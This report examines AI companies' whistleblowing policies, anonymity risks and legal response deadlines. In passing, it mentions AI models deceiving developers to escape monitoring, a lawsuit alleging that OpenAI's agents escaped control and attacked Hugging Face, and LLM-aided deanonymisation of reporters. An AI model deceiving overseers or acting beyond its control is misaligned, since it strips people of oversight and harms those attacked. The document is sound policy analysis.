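Anthropic released a new version to its staff in February 2026 and later posted it publicly. The institute scored the text dated 24 March. According to Anthropic, the new version adds reporting channels, lets employees ask informally about possible violations, and matches version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The informal inquiry is an improvement because it lets an employee ask whether something she has seen breaks the plan before she accuses anyone.

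Matching the policy to version 3.0 probably narrowed what people can report. The Future of Life Institute criticises that version for retreating from Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause. In December, an employee could have reported the company for continuing without the safeguards it had promised, but the same conduct might now comply with the plan. Any channel for reporting breaches of a company's own rules has this defect, because the company can loosen the rules. The rules also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

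Anthropic's other, unpublished policy partly makes up for this. The company says the policy broadly covers violations of law, company policies and Anthropic's standards, so it should cover breaches of SB 53, but outsiders cannot check who receives reports made under it.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, according to its web page on the rules for raising concerns. Under the first published rules, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could use the line or take a concern to any member of the legal team.

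AIWI objected to the legal team's role, quoting a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". A lawyer who reads the engineer's test log might see it mainly as a legal risk to the company. If she later sued over retaliation, the company could also invoke attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers secret, to withhold evidence from her. A sensible lawyer may still want the danger fixed, since a disaster would harm the company far more than a delay, but the engineer cannot rely on this.

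OpenAI's new *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, puts the Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line and of reviewing reports. Staff may still report misconduct to Legal. AIWI considers this a partial answer to its objection, because OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, human resources and the executives, and does not rule out claiming privilege.

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, outside workers and anyone else who provides services to the company, so a contracted red-teamer could use it. It protects people who report in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief, a stricter test than sincere belief.

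OpenAI's next steps depend on whether the report concerns misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern". In a misconduct case, OpenAI checks that the people handling the report have no conflict of interest and assigns it to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. If the allegations are serious, it may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

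OpenAI treats safety concerns differently. These include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI encourages staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject-matter experts then consider whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is so, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

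The distinction is defensible because competent people often disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and a compliance officer should not overrule the safety team merely because one member lost an argument. But suppose everyone with authority over the release knew about the safety engineer's 14 successes and approved it anyway. Compliance could correctly conclude that the right people had decided with enough information, and end the review without anyone reconsidering whether the release was dangerous.

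She might do better to describe the problem as misconduct, which for OpenAI includes violations of law related to AI safety. She will probably get a review if she writes that the safeguards are too weak, but she has a strong argument for an investigation if she writes that the company has broken its published framework, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI could dispute that argument, because its text also lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern.

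An engineer's concern may not stop a release at OpenAI even if the Safety Advisory Group agrees with it, because the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent of the executives, but OpenAI's policy gives staff no direct way to reach it.

AIWI judged OpenAI's 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, but they may have contributed little to the improvements, because OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. The policy contained no commitment to quarterly reports to officers and directors, no separate process for reports about senior leaders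 and no right of appeal. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

OpenAI's text may go further than SB 53 in one respect. It does not restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees, which AIWI takes as a sign that OpenAI treats all its staff as covered. If so, the product engineer who saw his colleague's test log could also use the channel, but a court would not have to treat him as a covered employee just because the company let him use it.

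### Google, Meta, xAI and the others

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct names channels through which employees and outside workers can report concerns, and it forbids retaliation. The company gave the Future of Life Institute more detail in a survey, but in 2026 it answered only that nothing had changed since the previous year. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Even a competent investigator might therefore be able to take a report only to the people who want the release.

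Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available only to staff, although the company's code of conduct summarises it. In 2026 Meta told the institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and catastrophic dangers. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The two officers hold senior positions in the work that a report is likely to criticise, and Meta's description includes no alternative route for reports about them. The wording of the planned procedure closely follows SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. If Meta is a large frontier developer under that act, it was still developing the required channel months after the duty began.

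xAI explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it kept its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". The same is true of most companies' internal rules, and it is a poor reason for secrecy, since people who are considering a job at xAI would also benefit from reading them. The company says that its employees have whistleblower protections that let them warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

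In January 2026, LawAI did not class xAI as a large frontier developer, so SB 53's requirement to run an anonymous reporting channel did not appear to apply to it. SpaceX bought xAI the following month. The purchase may have made xAI subject to the requirement, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold.

Mistral, a French company, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but publishes neither the policy nor the procedure. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to a compliance officer and mentions whistleblower rules that outsiders cannot read. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. A company that publishes nothing may still have a channel, because the European directive generally requires one at companies with 50 or more workers.

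### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The newest edition of the index appeared in July 2026 and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on each of the 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. The table shows the average score in each category for the four highest-scoring companies.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
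|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, people and subjects covered (8 criteria) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection of the reporter (7 criteria) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation (5 criteria) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Records, training and quality checks (5 criteria) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI (4 criteria) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Main evidence | Published policy | Published policy | Survey | Harassment policy and survey |

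xAI scored 1.0, on the basis of a survey from the previous winter. Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The overall score averages the five category scores, so each of the four criteria about AI counts twice as much as each of the eight about ways to report. If all 29 criteria counted equally, Anthropic would score about 5.9 and OpenAI about 5.8.

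At least one score also looks mistaken. The institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous communication, although the January 2026 policy states that the company can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. With full marks on that criterion, OpenAI would have scored almost as high as Anthropic.

The two outside assessments differ on whether OpenAI has a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one, while AIWI found no commitment to a separate process in the published policy. The difference may come from the institute's survey, in which OpenAI said that people can report to a board member or a board committee. The published policy does not list a board member among the recipients of reports.

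Google's score is almost the same as Anthropic's, but it warrants the most caution because it depends on survey answers that outsiders cannot compare with a published policy. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page of its campaign for companies to publish their policies, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

The institute gave a company 0 wherever it had no information. All nine companies scored 0 for keeping secure records, measuring how well the channel works and having it independently audited, but this may mean only that they have disclosed nothing about these things. Whether they keep private records is particularly important, because a company cannot learn from reports it does not log.

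### AIWI's three levels of transparency

AIWI does not score the quality of a channel. It asks how much a company lets outsiders see, and distinguishes three levels:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy, with perhaps a general promise not to retaliate and an address for reports.
- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself, including who may report, what they may report, who investigates, how long this takes and how to appeal.
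- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the channel works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left.

AIWI's comparison of six companies placed only OpenAI at Level 1, but it came out before Anthropic published part of its policy. AIWI says the other four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, still had not published theirs after that. The Level 1 standard is looser in practice than as written, since OpenAI's policy has no appeal procedure and Anthropic published only the rules that concern its Responsible Scaling Policy.

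A company can also reach Level 1 with a bad policy, as AIWI points out. Publishing a policy lets lawyers, journalists and job applicants find its faults, and OpenAI's 2024 policy received that kind of scrutiny.

### Who publishes the number and outcome of reports

None of the nine AI developers in the index regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Anthropic has come closest. Its December 2025 policy commits it to monitoring compliance, with internal and external reviews. AIWI notes that Anthropic had earlier shared some information about use of the channel informally, in a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had not committed to publishing such information regularly.

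Companies in other industries routinely publish information about their whistleblowing channels. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the companies that are open about their channels and publish annual statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published figures on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Microsoft's example shows that a large technology company can publish such figures, but company-wide figures may reveal little about reports on AI.

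A company that receives very few reports may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and reports that many did not know about their company's system or did not understand it. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually distrustful, so these accounts cannot show how common such problems are. But they suggest that companies should publish anonymous surveys of staff awareness and trust alongside the number of reports.

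## Anonymity: how a reporter's identity is protected and lost

Employees who think managers find out who has taken a training course are unlikely to put their names on a report. Anonymous channels exist for such people. Their software can hide a reporter's name well, but it does much less to hide what she knows, which may be enough to identify her in a small team.

### How an anonymous two-way system works

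A company can read an unsigned letter but cannot reply to it. A two-way system solves this with a mailbox that the reporter can open without giving a name. Suppose the safety engineer with 14 successful attacks in her log uses EthicsPoint, which the vendor NAVEX runs for other organisations:

1. She fills in a web form or telephones a call centre. She can attach files, and NAVEX's *Whistleblowing Process* promises to remove their metadata, the hidden details that a program stores with a file, such as its author's name.
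2. The system gives her a random number called a report key, and she chooses a password.
3. The vendor forwards the report to the company's hotline team. According to EthicsPoint's *Frequently asked questions*, the system neither notifies the people she has accused nor lets them read the report.
4. The team posts a reply or a question. The first reply is often only a generic assurance that someone is looking into the matter, as NAVEX's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* concedes.
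5. She returns with her key and password, reads the message and answers it.

If a reporter loses the key or the password, she has to file a new report and mention the old one. GlobaLeaks, free software for whistleblowing sites, gives the reporter a single 16-digit receipt instead. GlobaLeaks' *Application Security* explains that the receipt looks like a telephone number so that she can hide it more easily, and that the server keeps only a hash, a scrambled version it uses to check the number without storing the number itself.

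OpenAI's Integrity Line also allows anonymous exchanges. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* provides a similar inbox for reports to a regulator, the European AI Office. Contractors as well as employees may use it, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, so the red-teamer could too if her client is within the office's remit.

The employer, the vendor and the network each see something different.

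The employer sees the report's text, its attachments and roughly when they arrived. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. But that applies only to the hotline, and the reporter's work laptop may still hold a record of the visit. GlobaLeaks lists browser history, malware and data stored outside the platform among the threats to anonymity.

The vendor's server receives the text and the reporter's IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) acknowledges that many users doubt the address goes untraced. Biogen, a drug company, tells its staff that NAVEX is contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity. This promise about what the vendor will do with the data is useful, but it does not delete the data.

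Anyone watching the network can see a reporter's IP address and the site she visits, even if encryption hides what she types. Hush Line's *Threat Model*, which describes the risks of using that tip-line service, recommends Tor, which relays a connection through several computers to hide its origin. The employer runs the office network, and if its records show that one laptop opened the hotline's site at 19:40 and a report arrived at 19:55, the report key and password don't protect her identity. Using a personal phone on a different network is the simplest precaution.

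### The duty of confidentiality in Article 16

Article 16 of the European Union's whistleblower directive forbids the people who receive a report to disclose the reporter's identity, without her explicit consent, to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports. The same rule applies to any information from which someone could deduce her identity, directly or indirectly. A compliance officer therefore may not tell the reporter's manager that the report came from "someone at Tuesday's meeting". An outside vendor that runs the channel must also keep her identity confidential.

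Under Article 16's one exception, recipients may disclose the reporter's identity if EU or national law obliges them to and disclosure is necessary and proportionate in an investigation by a national authority or in court proceedings. For example, a manager on trial for fraud may need to know who accused him to defend himself. The reporter must be told beforehand, with written reasons from the authority, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or the trial.

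Member states must penalise breaches of this duty. The directive lets each state decide whether anonymous reports must be accepted. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected against retaliation if they met the directive's other conditions.

OpenAI repeats the consent rule almost word for word in the European appendix to its policy. Elsewhere it promises only that it will share information on a "strict need-to-know basis", so the company decides who needs to know.

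Article 16 restricts people who already know the reporter's identity, but it does not expressly forbid a manager from trying to work out who the reporter is.

### How a report without a name can identify its author

Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, treat anonymity as a matter of degree. A reporter's anonymity set is the group of people an observer cannot distinguish her from. In their invented example, an employee of a paint company reports that the head of her department poured a toxin into a sink "after our group meeting". The word "our" places her among the five people in the group, and if she alone stayed behind after the meeting, the set shrinks to one. A report that named the culprit, the date and the chemical but left out the meeting could reveal less about her.

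In an AI company, the set of possible reporters may be small from the start, because few people know the result of a given test before release. The file system may record who opened the test log and when. Timing can narrow the set further. If the report arrives the morning after a test ends, the reporter is probably someone who read the results that night.

Bayes' rule shows how such clues combine. For each person i who could have known, the probability that i is the reporter, given the evidence E, is:

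P(i | E) = P(E | i) × P(i) ÷ Σⱼ [P(E | j) × P(j)]

P(i) is the probability that i is the reporter before anyone considers the evidence. P(E | i) is the probability of the evidence if i is the reporter. The sum runs over everyone who could have known.

Suppose 40 people had access to the engineer's log. Twelve of them attended the meeting at which her manager announced that the release would go ahead, and four of those twelve, including the engineer, had raised the matter before. The anonymous report quotes a remark from the meeting. The manager estimates that each of the four is five times as likely to report as anyone else, and that someone who attended is ten times as likely to quote the remark as someone who could only have heard about it. He multiplies these two factors to give each person a weight, then divides that weight by the total for all 40 people, 308, to get the probability that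 the person wrote the report.

| Group | People | Weight of each | Probability for each | Probability for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended and had raised the matter before | 4 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 16.2% | 64.9% |
| Attended but had not raised it | 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3.2% | 26.0% |
| Had access to the log only | 28 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.3% | 9.1% |

With no clues, the probability that the engineer was the reporter was 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and it is now 16.2%. A less careful manager might assume that the reporter is one of the four and give each of them a probability of 25%.

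Then the security team finds that only the engineer opened the log on the night before the report arrived. If this is ten times as likely if she wrote the report as it is if any one colleague did, her weight rises from 50 to 500. Everyone else's weights still add up to 258, so the probability that she is the reporter is 66%. If the report also contains a phrase she often uses, and this is five times as likely if she wrote it, the probability rises to 91%.

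The ratios are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Multiplying them is correct only if the clues are independent given who the reporter is. The engineer may have reopened the log because she had argued about it at the meeting, whether or not she then reported anything. A manager who counts the argument and the late-night visit as separate clues will be too confident that she is the reporter.

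The list of 40 may also omit the reporter. The product engineer does not appear in the access records because a colleague showed him the log. If he is the reporter, the manager will assign him a probability of zero and spread the suspicion over 40 innocent people. A manager may also act on a probability much lower than 91%. He could exclude all four earlier critics from release meetings, although at least three of them reported nothing.

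### What software adds to the search

Software can search access records and messages much faster than a manager can. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a claim, which The Information attributed to one unnamed person, that OpenAI's security team uses ChatGPT to look for the sources of press leaks. The team reportedly gives a news article to a version that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email, and it finds files or conversations that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the claim concerns leaks to the press, not reports to the Integrity Line. But the same search would work on the text of a hotline report, so only rules and the people who enforce them would prevent it.

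Language models are also good at working out who wrote a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links, summarised what each person had written, and had an AI agent search the web for the author. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost $1 to $4. In a more realistic test, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, though nobody could fully verify those matches.

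The forum results probably overstate the danger to a careful reporter. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their real names may not have cared about anonymity. Those people had also left far more text than a hotline report contains. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) draws on research by Jacques Savoy which suggests that attribution by style becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words, and a typical report is probably much shorter. But the agent had to search the whole web, whereas the manager has only 40 candidates and the company stores their emails. With so few candidates, even a weak resemblance in style is useful.

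### How a channel can protect the reporter

The company can weaken most of these clues if it designs the channel with them in mind.

The first safeguard is to let very few people see the original text. If one or two intake officers read it and give everyone else a summary in their own words, the engineer's manager never sees the phrase that raised the probability that she is the reporter from 66% to 91%.

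Intake should also be separate from line management. A line manager can make a good guess at who sent a report because he knows who attended the relevant meeting and who argued with him. An officer in another department lacks that knowledge and has less reason to identify the reporter. The European directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up reports, but this protects the reporter's identity only if that person does not ask the manager who might have sent the report.

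Intake staff can rewrite identifying details before the report goes further. If they leave out the remark from the meeting, attendance is no longer a clue, and the engineer's probability in the table falls from 16.2% to 8.9%. If 200 people could read the log instead of 40, it would fall to 2.3%. Sharing test results widely among staff therefore also protects future reporters, though a company may not want so many people to know how a model can help with an attack.

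Rewriting a report to protect the reporter can also leave an investigator with nothing to check. Staufer and colleagues give an example whose final version says only that somebody poured a liquid into a "recepticle" in some room on some date. The misspelling could still point to an employee who always makes it. The researchers built a tool that flags risky words, lets the reporter decide what to keep, and uses a language model to put the rest into a neutral style. On film reviews by 62 people, it cut the accuracy of author-identification software from 98.81% to 31.22%. A random guess would be right less than 2% of the time, so the rewritten reviews still contained much of the writers' identifiable style.

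Newer methods face the same trade-off. In a test reported in *I Am No One* (2026), one method hid the author of a long blog post by reducing it to a single sentence, while another shortened it just as severely and still failed to hide him. The paper's own method kept the post's structure and also hid him. According to *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), removing only names and similar identifiers is not enough, because other details in the text can lead back to the person. An AI company employee who asks her employer's chatbot to disguise her style also gives her employer the draft.

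The investigator can also protect the reporter's identity through the way he requests records. If he asks for the test logs of only one release, everyone involved learns that someone has complained about it. They learn much less if he asks for the logs of the last five releases.

Finally, the company can forbid anyone to try to identify a reporter. NAVEX's promise to Biogen binds only the vendor, so the company needs its own rule for managers and its security team, and should discipline anyone who breaks it. The rule should cover searches of access records and messages. These searches may themselves be logged, and an auditor could check the logs after each anonymous report so that the engineer doesn't have to trust the people she fears to follow the rule.

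### What anonymity costs the investigation

Critics of anonymous channels object that follow-up is harder, that the recipient cannot judge the reporter's credibility, and that malicious people will abuse them.

A mailbox reduces the problem of following up with an anonymous reporter but doesn't remove it. NAVEX notes that investigators usually telephone or email people who give their names, while an anonymous reporter has to come back and look for questions. If she stops looking, nobody can reach her. Georgia Tech therefore urges people to give as much detail as possible in the first report, and OpenAI warns that it may not be able to investigate a vague one. Because details can also identify her, she can leave out those about herself, such as the meeting, and include those about the test, such as the model version and the prompts she used.

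An investigator who doesn't know who wrote a report cannot check whether the reporter understands the system or has a grudge. This matters more when the evidence is a private conversation and the investigator must decide whom to believe than when the report is technical and the investigator can check the logs and repeat the tests. An intermediary can help by confirming that the reporter works on the relevant team without revealing who they are. In US finance, a lawyer can submit a tip for a client who stays anonymous.

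The hardest objection to anonymous reporting is that it allows malicious reports. The directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods, but authorities cannot penalise someone they cannot identify. The better safeguard is to protect the accused, who keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard under the directive. Authorities must also keep their identities secret during the investigation. A false claim about a test result is fairly easy to disprove, but a false claim that a manager privately told his team to ignore the result is harder to disprove and may damage his reputation for years.

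None of this establishes how often anonymous reports fail or deceive. Comparing the substantiation rates of anonymous and named reports can mislead, because people choose whether to give their names. Some stay anonymous because the person they accuse is powerful, others because their evidence is weak. A lower rate for anonymous reports would not prove that the same people would have made better reports under their own names. Many might have made none, since fear of retaliation was common even among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. Nobody can count the reports that would not have been made without anonymity, though the case for accepting anonymous reports rests largely on them.

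### When a named report serves her better

Anonymity gives little protection to someone whose report could only have come from her. If the engineer's manager is 91% sure that she wrote the report, sending it anonymously carries most of the risk of a named report and few of its benefits. If she reported confidentially under her own name, the investigator could call her and go through the log with her. There would also be a record that the company knew she had reported, which she may need if she later has to prove retaliation.

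She should give her name only if the law protects her and the recipient is independent of her manager and bound to keep her name secret. In California she can probably rely on section 1102.5 if she reports a breach of SB 53. The red-teamer cannot rely on it, so she has more reason to stay anonymous. The product engineer also has more reason to stay anonymous. Section 1102.5 covers him, but his name is not on the access list and nobody has reason to suspect him. He should still think about the colleague who showed him the log, because that colleague is on the list.

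A reporter who is unsure about giving her name can start anonymously. She can give it later, after seeing how the investigator handles her first answers, but she cannot then take it back. OpenAI says it may ask an anonymous reporter to meet, and that she can decline. Until she gives her name, she should keep her report key somewhere other than her work laptop. The key lets her answer questions and may later help her prove that the report was hers.

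## Response deadlines

An anonymous reporter who opens her mailbox and finds it empty cannot tell whether the company is investigating her report or ignoring it. How long it may keep her waiting depends on which of five clocks the rules have set:

- acknowledgement, or confirming that the report has arrived;
- feedback, or telling the reporter what the recipient has done or plans to do;
- investigation, or reaching a finding;
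- correction, or removing the danger;
- notification, or telling a public authority.

Deadlines for giving feedback, fixing the problem and filing a retaliation claim are easy to confuse. A company that promises a response within 30 days has usually promised feedback, and it can keep that promise while the danger remains. The time limit for filing a retaliation claim may also be running while the reporter waits.

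### Acknowledgement and feedback

Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. If a company never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days end. The longest lawful wait for feedback is three months and a week.

Public authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, but they can take up to six months to give feedback in "duly justified cases". They may skip the acknowledgement if the reporter asks them to or if sending it would endanger her anonymity. An authority that cannot deal with the breach must pass the report on "within a reasonable time" to one that can. A reporter who guesses wrong about which office handles AI could therefore wait weeks longer.

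Feedback can also contain little information, because a plan counts as feedback. A company could write in the third month only that it intends to examine the test log.

The directive requires member states to penalise people who obstruct reports, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporter's identity. It does not require penalties for late answers, though a state may add its own. Anonymous reporters may have weaker rights, because the directive requires companies to follow up anonymous reports only where national law does.

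California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send monthly updates to a covered employee who uses its anonymous channel, describing the status of the investigation and the company's response. It sets no deadline for acknowledging a report. LawAI puts the maximum fine for breaking California's whistleblower rules at $10,000 per violation, which it considers far too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, also allows injunctions and legal fees. An employee might therefore ask a court to order the updates, but she would probably have to give up her anonymity.

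Some companies promise more. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, "absent extenuating circumstances", to send an update within 30 days. AIWI counted these periods among the improvements in OpenAI's 2026 policy, but they appear only in the procedure for misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review ends, but it sets no deadline. The engineer with 14 successful attacks in her log therefore has another reason to describe the problem as misconduct if she can. SB 53's monthly updates would apply under either label if she meets the act's conditions for using the channel.

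### Finishing the investigation and removing the danger

Neither the directive nor SB 53 sets a deadline for a company to finish investigating. The directive requires "diligent follow-up" and obliges authorities to tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation, but it does not say by when. The US nuclear regulator does set itself handling times. Some vagueness is sensible, because an investigator may be able to rerun a test in a day but need weeks to establish who left its result out of a published report.

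SB 53 sets no deadline for correcting a problem either, and its duty to give updates does not require a correction. A developer could write to the engineer every month that it was still reviewing her report and had taken no action. The act calls for a "reasonable" internal process, so a court might eventually object to a long run of identical letters. LawAI sees a more practical value in the updates, because an employee who learns from them that the response is inadequate can take the matter outside the company.

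A duty to correct the flaw has to come from another source. If a large developer promises in its published framework not to release a model with this kind of flaw, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But this duty depends on what the company chose to promise, and it isn't tied to the date of the engineer's report.

The pending federal whistleblower bill also sets no deadline for an appropriate response to a danger, so an engineer cannot know whether a week of silence already counts as a failure to respond appropriately.

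### Notifying an authority

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets its strictest deadlines for reporting incidents rather than for handling warnings. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million.

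An employee's warning does not start either reporting deadline. According to LawAI, a developer need not tell the office about a danger, even a specific and substantial one, until it becomes an incident. LawAI thinks employees can probably rely on the 24-hour rule only after an incident has caused harm and more harm is imminent. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which can be a reportable incident before anyone is hurt.

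These deadlines also use a slightly narrower definition of an incident than the whistleblower sections do. Theft of a model's weights that causes only financial loss is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower sections, but not under the reporting duty.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must separately send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries could reveal a danger before anything goes wrong, but they would not cover what customers might do with the engineer's model.

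A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 shows how much may fall outside the reporting duty. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims. Even if they are true, the difference does not prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, because SB 53 requires reports to the state, not the public, and counts loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

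CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the suit's legal grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, not a breach of SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on the incident reports it receives. From the same date, the attorney general must produce an annual report on warnings from covered employees. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and SB 53 does not require either to show how quickly anyone acted.

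### When a reporter may go public

In Europe, Article 15 of the directive protects a person who discloses a breach publicly if she has already reported it to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and no appropriate action was taken within the time allowed for feedback. This is the closest the directive comes to a deadline for correction. A company or authority that replies on time but does nothing may still miss that deadline. An internal report alone does not qualify her for protection on this ground, however long the company ignores it.

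The wording also creates a risk for the reporter, because this condition depends on whether anyone took appropriate action, whereas most of the directive's other conditions depend on what the reporter reasonably believed. A reporter who hears nothing might go public without knowing that the authority had already acted.

A whistleblower may go public without waiting for a response if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence.

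An engineer who expects a dangerous release within days could argue that the danger is imminent. Her case would be stronger if the company planned to let people download the model's weights, because the company could not recall those copies, whereas it could still withdraw a model that ran only on its own servers.

None of these deadlines obliges her to wait before she goes to an authority, in Europe or in California.

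### A report three weeks before a release

Suppose the safety engineer reports her 14 successes on Monday 1 March 2027, and her company plans to release the model on Monday 22 March. She writes that the release would break the company's published framework. The table gives the latest date on which each rule would produce a result, assuming all the rules applied to her. OpenAI's misconduct policy serves as an example of a company's own promises.

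| Latest date | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | OpenAI's policy | Acknowledgement |
| 8 March | EU directive | Acknowledgement from the company, or from an authority if she reported there |
| 22 March (release) | SB 53 | Public summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk |
| 31 March | OpenAI's policy | Update |
| 31 March | SB 53 | Officers and directors see the report, if the company uses calendar quarters |
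| About 1 April | SB 53 | First monthly update |
| 8 June | EU directive | Feedback; Article 15 may then protect public disclosure if she also reported to an authority on 1 March |
| 8 September | EU directive | Feedback from an authority that can justify the extra time |
| No date | SB 53's 15-day and 24-hour rules | Nothing, because a test result is not a critical safety incident |
| No date | All of these rules | Completed investigation and corrected flaw |

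The dates for authorities assume that they count from their acknowledgement, which the directive leaves unclear.

By launch day, the engineer can count only on an acknowledgement, so the company could meet every deadline in the table and still release the model unchanged.

Only the public summary is tied to the release itself. SB 53 bans misleading statements by the company, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company will find it harder to rely on that exception once a whistleblower's report is on file. The difficulty for the whistleblower is that an attack directed by a human may not count as a catastrophic risk.

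Developers can also release a new model before the directive requires them to answer a report about the previous one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If someone in Europe had reported a flaw in Opus 5 on its release day and received an acknowledgement a week later, the feedback could lawfully have arrived as late as 31 October, 39 days after the release of Opus 5.5, which might have inherited the flaw.

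An attack by AI agents can be over within the week that the directive allows for acknowledging a report. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took during an attack between 9 and 13 July.

### Faster handling for urgent reports

The directive lets member states allow authorities that receive too many reports to deal with serious breaches first, though the deadlines for the other reports still apply. A company can sort its reports in the same way, but severity alone is a poor guide to urgency, because a moderate flaw in a model due for release tomorrow needs attention before a grave flaw in one due next year. It makes more sense to count back from the release date, or from any other point after which the company cannot easily undo the harm.

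A quick technical check might be enough to triage the engineer's report. If her success rate of 7% is right and each attempt is independent, the probability that 50 new attempts all fail is 0.93^50, or about 2.7%. One success would show that the model can still give the dangerous help. Fifty failures would suggest that 7% is too high but would not rule out the problem, because with a true rate of 1%, all 50 attempts would fail about 61% of the time.

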